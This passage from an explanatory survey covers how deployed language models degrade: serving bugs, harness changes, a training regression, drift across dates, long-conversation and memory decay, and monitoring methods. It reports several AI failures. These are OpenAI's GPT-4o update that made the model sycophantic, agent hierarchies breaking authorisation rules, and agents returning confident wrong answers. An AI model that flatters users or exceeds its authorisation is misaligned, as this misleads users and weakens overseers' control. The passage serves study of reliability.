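At about the same time, Anthropic released new code for selecting tokens, which exposed a hidden fault in the compiler for the TPUs. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The fault occasionally made this method drop the most probable one, even though the model's weights still produced the right probabilities. Claude Haiku 3.5 had this problem for almost two weeks.

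On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the routing error affect many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to all platforms by 18 September.

The routing error affected users unevenly, so two customers could have had quite different experiences of the same model on the same day. The average would barely have shown this, because even if every misrouted request had failed, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the overall success rate by less than one percentage point. But the routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to a wrong server was likely to stay there for the follow-up messages. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at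 least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline users reported. The company explains, in report passages quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that inserts a stray character may see the error message, remove the character and still pass a test that checks only the finished program. The three faults also overlapped and had different symptoms on different hardware, which made it hard to recognise that the decline had several causes.

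Many users had suspected Anthropic of lowering quality at busy times to save money. The company replied that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This is compatible with the finding about batch size, since load can change the wording of an answer without making answers worse on average.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse. This time the causes were in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes across Claude Code and two related products.

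On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had been much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the program and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default. The company restored high effort on 7 April after users said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple work.

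Anthropic's second change, on 26 March, was meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. The change was supposed to delete older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a programming error repeated the deletion on every later turn. The model was left with only its most recent block of reasoning, and a message sent in the middle of a task could remove even the reasoning for that task. Claude kept working but became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

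Servers can store the processed form of a conversation and reuse it on the next turn. The error also made this stored copy useless by deleting part of the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly quickly. It fixed the error on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write long answers, and added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic removed the lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It did not publish the size of that evaluation, so outsiders can't judge how much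 of the drop might be chance, though chance is less likely because both models dropped by the same amount.

Each change got through Anthropic's testing for a different reason. The tests showed a small loss in performance from lower effort, but the company underestimated how much users would mind. The deletion error appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so it got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing the error in most sessions. The brevity instruction passed because the original tests did not cover the work it harmed.

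Each change also affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the reports from the usual variation in user feedback. The API was unaffected throughout, so a researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through it in early April would have missed the problems that programmers were having with the same weights in Claude Code.

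### A regression caused by training

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a regression in the weights themselves. OpenAI had combined several training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. It said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more prone to flattery.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on whether ChatGPT users gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Reward signals are the ratings a model's replies receive in training, and their relative weights determine what the model learns. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

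An example with invented numbers shows how two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. If it makes up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64. If approval starts with no weight and two changes each add 20 percentage points, both could pass when tested separately and still produce a model that flatters users when combined.

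Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none specifically reported sycophancy. The company gave more weight to its test results and its trial with users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poor evidence about sycophancy because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped to cause the problem.

OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release, and restoring the previous version took about 24 hours. The company had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems, including unreliability and deception, as possible reasons to block a release.

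### The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions

The idea that chatbots get worse after release became popular in the summer of 2023, largely because of one paper. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. These models are long obsolete, but the dispute over the paper's results is still useful.

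The best-known result came from asking the models whether a number was prime. In the paper's later version, which used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also stopped following the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the paper's first version, argues that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown any loss of ability. The first version had tested the model only on prime numbers, so a change in its usual answer looked like a sharp drop in mathematical skill. When the critics added composite numbers, they found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite".

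The March model scored 84% on the later version's balanced test, where always answering "prime" would have scored only 50%. This probably differs from the critics' finding because the two tests used different composite numbers. The critics excluded any with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in 5 or an even digit. Calling those numbers composite and every other number prime would give a score of about 84%. The March model's score therefore does not show that it could test whether a number was prime, although it did use its written steps to get better results than the June model.

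The programming test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without any editing fell from 52% for the March model to 10% for the June model. The June model had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which made it invalid as a program. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June model solved 70% of the problems and the March model still solved 52%. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to give only the code.

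The change was probably an improvement for a programmer copying code from a chat window, but it was still a failure for a company whose software ran the model's code automatically. The critics accept this, noting that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model has lost no ability.

Some of the other results are harder to explain as formatting. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June, mostly because it began declining to give opinions. On a US medical licensing exam, its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed because the update corrected some old mistakes and introduced new ones. Chance explains only a small part of the change in GPT-3.5's opinions, which differed in 27% of cases between the two versions. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, its opinions differed in 2.8% of cases for the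 March version and 7.0% for the June version.

### Drift from day to day

Comparing a model's answers on two dates cannot show whether it changed gradually or suddenly. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) followed models through the 2024 US election season and found several sudden changes in their answers. One, at the beginning of October, coincided with a switch from one GPT-4o snapshot to the next. The researchers found no clear reason for another, on 24 September. These models had no access to online information, so news was not the cause.

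Sudden changes in a model's behaviour can be large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 run through the API two months apart. In long conversations, the model showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as good ones in August 2025, and roughly the reverse in October. Other researchers had run the August test, so a difference in procedure might explain some of the gap. But ChatGPT-4o got similar results both times, which suggests that most of the gap came from a change in ChatGPT-5.

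Even a dated snapshot may not guarantee the same behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024 to evaluate other agents. In May 2026, the agents' preferences were strongly linked to one another, with an average score of 1.18 over eight runs. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs. According to the paper, a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but an exact zero in every run could also come from a fault in the experiment's own software, such as a failure to read a slightly different answer format.

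*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) provides the most detailed record of daily changes. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces to put the same questions twice a day to five chatbot configurations (Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings). Each configuration rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale from 1 to 5, for a total of 16,500 judgements.

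On the presidential actions, two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day. After that, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points between the first day and the twenty-fifth for every configuration except Mistral's. For most of the chatbots, waiting almost a month changed a rating less than switching to another company's chatbot on the same day.

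During this slow drift, Vasilyev found three abrupt changes that users could hardly have noticed. On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service. The main visible sign was a renamed option, but the chatbot's average confidence in its ratings of the presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Its ratings also became milder and more consistent from run to run. The drop in confidence is hard to dispute, because confidence was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it.

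The evidence for the change in Sonnet 5 is less direct. On six days in September, the model gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, wrote comments that were about 16% longer, and rated the reforms as having smaller effects. Models don't reliably report their own cutoffs, but the answers reverted on the one day in the middle of this period when it again gave January. Anthropic may have been serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

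On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave more neutral ratings at both effort settings. The share of zero ratings rose to 8% at high effort and 14% at maximum effort, from no more than 2.5% on other days. Both settings returned to normal on the day of the release. Vasilyev chose these five days after seeing the data, which makes them look more striking than days chosen in advance. A comparison of all the days before the release with all the days after it still found significant differences on 11 of 12 measures, but that test treats days as interchangeable, so a gradual trend could also have contributed. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and the cause remains unknown.

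## How long conversations and long-running agents degrade

A chatbot can get worse during a single conversation while its weights and the service around it stay the same. The model keeps no memory between turns, so the harness normally sends it the whole conversation each time the user writes. By turn 30, the input contains 29 of the model's own replies, and any mistakes in them are part of what the model works from. An agent that runs for weeks has the same problem with its stored memory, much of which the model may have written. Removing a model's earlier output can also degrade its behaviour. Claude Code became forgetful when a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning.

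### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent must get every step right, and each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others. The chance of completing the task is pⁿ, which is the constant-hazard formula with steps in place of time. For 100 steps,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step therefore fails nearly two thirds of its 100-step tasks.

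The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If the agent gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. It then completes 90% of the tasks, the same share as an agent that gets 0.1% of steps wrong and fixes none of its errors.

As with single requests, errors that cluster in a few tasks cause fewer tasks to fail than the formula predicts. But if each step gets harder as the conversation grows, the agent will complete fewer long tasks than its performance on early steps suggests.

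### The half-life of an agent

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. METR's test tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

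Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, like that of a radioactive material. If λ is the hazard rate, the lengths at which the agent succeeds 50% and 80% of the time satisfy

0.5 = exp(−λT₅₀) and 0.8 = exp(−λT₈₀).

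Taking logarithms and dividing one by the other removes λ:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322.

An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should therefore complete 80% of 19-minute tasks and 99% of tasks that are about 52 seconds long. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

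Ord's data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR. The exponential curve seemed to fit the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, fairly close to the 19 minutes the exponential curve predicted. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. But he had not tested the fit formally and called for someone to do so.

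### Evidence against a constant hazard

Kwa and colleagues had already found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons across the models they tested, whereas a constant hazard predicts about a third. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution:

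R(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

Here s sets the overall time scale. The hazard stays constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and most were near 0.6. At that value, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed length doubles, and T₈₀/T₅₀ is 0.322 to the power of 1/0.6, or about 0.15.

The table compares both predictions with METR's figures for three models. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report, as quoted by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, from February 2026.

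| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 80% horizon predicted with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min | 2 h 12 min |

The constant-hazard assumption works well for the oldest model and badly for the newest. Opus 4.6 also falls well short of the Weibull prediction, although individual estimates are noisy.

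As with a group of users who send different requests, the average hazard can fall just because some tasks are harder per minute than others. A falling hazard therefore does not have to mean that an agent becomes steadier as it works, since the hazard could be constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in 2025. METR's human curve combines people of different abilities, so the same effect could explain why Hamilton's estimate of k for humans was lower still, at about 0.37.

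METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had depended only on length, it would have had roughly a 50% chance on each task, and METR's usual six runs would have all had the same result on fewer than one task in ten. GPT-5's success on these tasks evidently depended far more on the particular task than on its length.

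A task's length is also an uneven guide to its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 of METR's tasks. Difficulty for AI barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Under a constant hazard, an agent that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute ones.

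Assuming a constant hazard is still a useful rule of thumb for a repetitive job whose steps are about equally hard, but it is a poor basis for predicting very high reliability. For GPT-5, it implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about seven seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

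### How precise the horizons are

The longest horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% after correcting a statistical error. Cotra, who works at METR, puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had few long tasks, and when it released its enlarged task set in January (METR, 2026), it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

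*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check but did worse on work where success depends on judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

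The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were wrong by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

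### What conversation history does to accuracy

METR's results cannot show whether an agent's own earlier output makes it fail. Şenol tested this more directly with two experiments in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (November 2026).

The first used 48 school mathematics problems, each split into four to nine pieces that the user revealed one at a time. In one condition, the model saw the user's messages and its own earlier replies, as in an ordinary chat. In the other, which Şenol calls a fresh prefix, it saw all the user's messages but none of its replies. Both conditions gave the model everything it needed to solve the problem.

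| Model | Correct with its own replies | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |

The difference for Llama 4 Scout was not statistically significant. Mistral 7B often kept asking for more information after the user had supplied the last piece, apparently because it had been asking all along. The version with replies was also longer, so some of the loss may come from length rather than their content.

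In the second experiment, the model had to keep track of something that kept changing, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, over a conversation of 100 turns. At each turn the user reported new events and asked a question, and a program calculated the exact answer. Şenol matched the difficulty of the questions to each model beforehand and kept the questions easy throughout some conversations, so that harder questions could not explain a decline.

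In one condition, the model received the full conversation. In the other, it received only the new message and a correct summary of the situation so far, written by the program. If the user reported a delivery to warehouse B at turn 7 and asked about the stock there at turn 8, the model in the second condition would receive the correct stock figure but none of the previous messages.

When the models were given the full conversation history, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. The decline was nearly the same for all three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. In conversations with only easy questions, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the verified summary.

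The models' own replies may not have caused this collapse, because the summary did more than remove them. It also shortened the input, supplied the correct figures and left the model with only the latest events to apply. Şenol therefore treats the second experiment as evidence that the models failed to track a changing situation in a growing conversation, and relies on the first to show the effect of the replies.

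### Why wrong answers stayed coherent

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20, but its replies gave little sign that anything was wrong. Its coherence score, which drops when one step of the reasoning contradicts the next, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Its stability score, which measures the similarity between several replies to the same input, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

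Neither score measures whether the reply matches the facts. Suppose a warehouse holds 40 crates, but several turns ago the model wrongly said it held 30. When ten more arrive, the model adds 10 to 30 and answers 40, although the warehouse now holds 50. The sum is right, the explanation is consistent, and the model will probably give the same answer if asked again. Şenol suggests that a long history anchors a model to its earlier position, which would explain why its replies became more alike as they became less accurate.

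### Whether newer models have the same problem

The models Şenol tested were small or old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, got too many of the hardest questions right during preparation, so Şenol could not include it in the long conversations.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models. Its benchmark, AgingBench, simulates an assistant that serves the same user over 50 to 200 sessions. In one test, the model received the whole history of 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens, and had to recall facts from the first eight. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 93% at session 8 to 8% at session 50. GPT-6 Luna's fell only from 100% to 94%, and Claude Haiku 5.5's stayed at 97%.

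A long history is no longer much of an obstacle to looking up a fact. Keeping a count is harder, and closer to what Şenol tested. Zhu and colleagues found that in histories of 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna could usually give the current value of something that had changed many times. But when they asked how many versions there had been, its accuracy fell to near zero as the number grew, even with every update in its context. The larger GPT-6 Sol answered 99% of all questions correctly in the 50-session histories, including those that required counting, so the limit depends on the model as well as the length.

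### Errors in stored memory

Most long-running agents can't reread everything, so the harness stores part of the past and gives the model what seems relevant. Zhu and colleagues describe four ways in which this memory ages:

- *Compression* loses details when the system summarises or rewrites its notes. The system has to decide what to keep before it knows what the user will ask.
- *Interference* occurs when the right fact is still in memory but similar entries crowd it out.
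- *Revision* errors occur when a fact has changed and the agent gives an old version.
- *Maintenance* losses follow an operation on the agent, such as replacing the model that writes its notes.

In session 1, a simulated user mentions that their library membership number is 46912. They mention their uncle's number, 98723, in session 14 and their cousin Alex's, 55834, in session 61. By session 200, the history contains 12 membership numbers belonging to other people, as well as conversations about the library that mention no number. When the user asks for their own number, the harness searches the stored conversations and passes the closest matches to the model. If these include Alex's number but not the user's, the model may answer 55834. This looks as plausible as the correct number, which is still in storage.

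The next table gives losses for six of the ten memory systems that Zhu and colleagues tested. GPT-6 Luna answered the questions and also wrote the memory in systems that use a model for this. Compression is the share of facts missing from memory at session 50. Interference is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on facts still in memory. Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave a version that was not current. Maintenance is the extra share of stored facts lost after GPT-4o-mini took over the memory at session 30.

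| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores and searches raw conversations | 0% | 37 | 54% | 0% |
| Model manages its own notes | 9% | 3 | 6% | 18% |
| Summarises | 56% | 21 | 13% | 24% |
| Consolidates within a size limit | 97% | 17 | 4% | −1% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 | 85% | 0% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 | 9% | 0% |

Memory systems that keep everything often return the wrong entry or an old one. Systems that rewrite their notes usually keep up with changes but lose facts that never changed. Zhu and colleagues rightly conclude that no system is best at everything, though SimpleMem, in which a model turns conversations into short entries for later search, came close with GPT-6 Luna and did even better with Claude Haiku 5.5.

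The maintenance figures come from replacing GPT-6 Luna with a much older model, which few owners would do. When GPT-6 Luna instead took over notes from GPT-4o-mini, the share of stored facts that survived to session 50 was 21 percentage points higher than without the change. But an upgrade can also do harm, as it did when Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5. The agent lost an extra 64% of its stored facts, because the newer model discarded far more when it rewrote the notes.

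Testing memory with direct questions probably overstates how well it works in use. When Zhu and colleagues asked for an email to "my current nutritionist" instead of asking for the nutritionist's name, accuracy fell. Most of the failed emails looked finished, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing name.

### When agents delegate to one another

An agent's input may also include the work of other agents, so an error can pass from one agent to the next. Adding agents can weaken control over them. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which some hierarchies of agents broke more authorisation rules as they delegated work through more layers, even when they completed more of the work.

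### Repairs that researchers have tested

The simplest fix is to remove the model's own earlier replies from the conversation. In Şenol's first experiment, this raised success by 21 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 29 for Mistral 7B. It occasionally did harm: across the three models, five problems were solved only with the replies kept, compared with 34 solved only with them removed.

The verified summary recovered much more in the long conversations, raising average accuracy over all 100 turns by 52 to 59 points. It also cut the input at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. But it depended on a program that always had the right answer, which is feasible for a stock ledger and much harder for a legal negotiation. Ordinary summaries written by a model lack that check, and GPT-6 Luna's summaries in AgingBench lost 56% of the facts.

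When a model relies on stored memory, the right fix for an error depends on where the error starts. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the relevant passages directly, it almost never answered wrongly, so most failures came from writing or searching the memory. A stronger model helps mainly when it also writes the notes. When models managed their own notes, accuracy at session 50 rose from 19% with GPT-4o-mini to 87% with GPT-6 Luna. When they searched raw conversations instead, it rose only from 58% to 62%, because a stronger model still can't use a passage that the search didn't return.

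Checkpoints are saved states that an agent can return to after a mistake. Neither Şenol nor Zhu and colleagues tested them, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of their value. If an agent succeeds at 99% of steps and has to restart a 100-step task after every failed attempt, it will need 2.7 attempts on average, or about 270 steps. If a reliable check follows every ten steps and the agent repeats only the failed block, it will need about 111 steps. The check has to compare the work with something outside the conversation, such as a stock count or a test of the finished program. A check for coherence alone would have missed most of the decline in Şenol's long conversations.

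## How drift is detected and behaviour is kept stable

Keeping a deployed model reliable takes repeated maintenance. The owner sets limits on acceptable performance, monitors the model for breaches, finds the cause of any breach, makes a repair, then retests the system and releases it. For example, a lender whose model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting might investigate if the model's AUROC falls below 0.65, or if a fifth more borrowers default than the model predicted. The lender should set these limits before release, because it is easy to find reasons to relax them after a bad month. Because borrowers take months to default, the lender also needs earlier warning signs.

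### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The quickest check compares the inputs a model receives now with those from a reference period. The usual measure in industry is the population stability index (PSI). If pⱼ is the share of reference inputs in category j and qⱼ is the current share, then

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ/qⱼ).

Suppose 50% of applicants used to have low incomes, 30% middle incomes and 20% high incomes, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. Then

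PSI = 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0 − 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063.

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher requires action. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that these cut-offs have no statistical justification, because the error rates they produce depend on the number of categories and the sample sizes. With ten categories and 100 applicants in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, which counts as moderate change under the rule.

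A sounder test multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of inputs in the two periods. If nothing has changed, the product approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, and with three categories it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. The lender's result is about 3.1 with 100 applicants in each period, which could easily be chance, but about 31 with 1,000, which almost certainly is not. With a million applicants in each period, even a PSI of 0.0001 would be statistically significant, though far too small to matter. The formula also fails if a category is empty in either period. Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, when some categories are small.

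Even a well-calibrated test shows only that the inputs have changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that measures of input change correlate weakly with losses in performance. A fault that empties a whole group of columns may do much less harm than slightly outdated values in another column. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic posts, therefore recommends monitoring a model's behaviour as well as its inputs.

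Comparing inputs also misses concept drift, and most checks examine one variable at a time, so they can overlook changes in how variables relate. If young applicants used to have low incomes and older ones high incomes, and the pattern reverses, the share in each age group and the share in each income band could stay the same. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, warn that hospitals can miss changes of this kind and keep relying on a model that has failed unnoticed.

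### Tracking errors as outcomes arrive

Comparing a model's predictions with actual outcomes measures what its owner cares about and can reveal concept drift. The main weakness is delay. As Leest and colleagues note, a subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a lender learns of a default months after making the loan. If the lender counts defaults in the first year of each loan, it will not have full results for January's loans until the following January, and it may make bad loans throughout that year.

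Some methods try to detect harm without waiting for outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes one that provably detects deterioration from the inputs alone, under certain assumptions about how the data change. Any such method needs assumptions of this kind, because pure concept drift doesn't change the distribution of the inputs.

When outcomes do arrive, a small rise in errors is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by adding up small deviations. If xᵢ is the error rate in week i and μ₀ is the normal rate, the chart starts at zero and plots

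Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k).

The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the chart raises an alarm when Sᵢ exceeds a threshold h. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual settings as k = σ/2 and h = 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the weekly rate in normal times.

Suppose the normal error rate is 10% and σ is one percentage point, so k is 0.5 and h is 4. If the error rate settles at 11.5%, S rises by about one point a week and passes 4 in the fifth week. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also describes an older method, the Shewhart chart, which tests each week's error rate separately. With the usual limit of three standard deviations above normal, or 13% here, it would have only about a 7% chance of raising an alarm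 in any given week.

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes missed or late detections more likely. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a system for auditing clinical risk models, tested several thresholds in 48 simulated runs covering 16 diseases, with an artificial shift halfway through each run. At 4σ, the charts caught 41 shifts and raised 59 false alarms. At 8σ, they caught 38 shifts and raised 11 false alarms, but the median detection delay rose from zero to two monitoring periods. If each period were a week, the lower threshold would give a false alarm about every ten weeks and the higher one about once a year.

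A CUSUM chart reacts slowly to a lasting change smaller than its allowance, such as a rise from 10% to 10.4% in the example. It can also miss serious harm to a small group, such as the users affected by Anthropic's routing error.

### Running the same prompts on a schedule

Customers of a commercial language model can't inspect its weights, but they can send it the same prompts every day and compare the answers. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a statistical test to judge whether the same model wrote texts collected on different dates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method tests for a difference larger than the usual variation. It can detect a single step of further training, and one-token prompts work almost as well as longer ones. If a provider doesn't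 reveal these probabilities, customers can only compare the text.

These tests show that a model has changed, but not whether it has got worse. To find that out, the customer needs many prompts with known correct answers. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each prompt correctly, its score on 200 prompts will often vary by up to four percentage points either way, so a real fall to 88% would be easy to miss.

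A fixed set of prompts also misses anything it does not cover, such as new kinds of user request or faults that appear only in long sessions. Testing long sessions requires checking answers against the facts, since coherence scores gave little warning in Şenol's conversations. Prompts sent through an API cannot reveal a fault in the provider's own app.

### Finding the cause

A model's owner cannot tell from an alarm alone what to repair. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One month, its records show much less listening. Subscribers may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave and the model may need retraining. Or a step that combines two database tables may have failed and filled the missing listening counts with zeros. In that case, the company should repair the database step rather than retrain the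 model on records in which active listeners appear idle.

The cause also determines how to estimate the drop in performance before outcomes arrive. Importance weighting takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble current ones, which assumes that the subscribers themselves have changed. Optimal transport matches current records to old ones and keeps the old outcomes, which assumes that only the recording has changed. Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of change and measured how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

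| What happened | Error if the owner assumes no change | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
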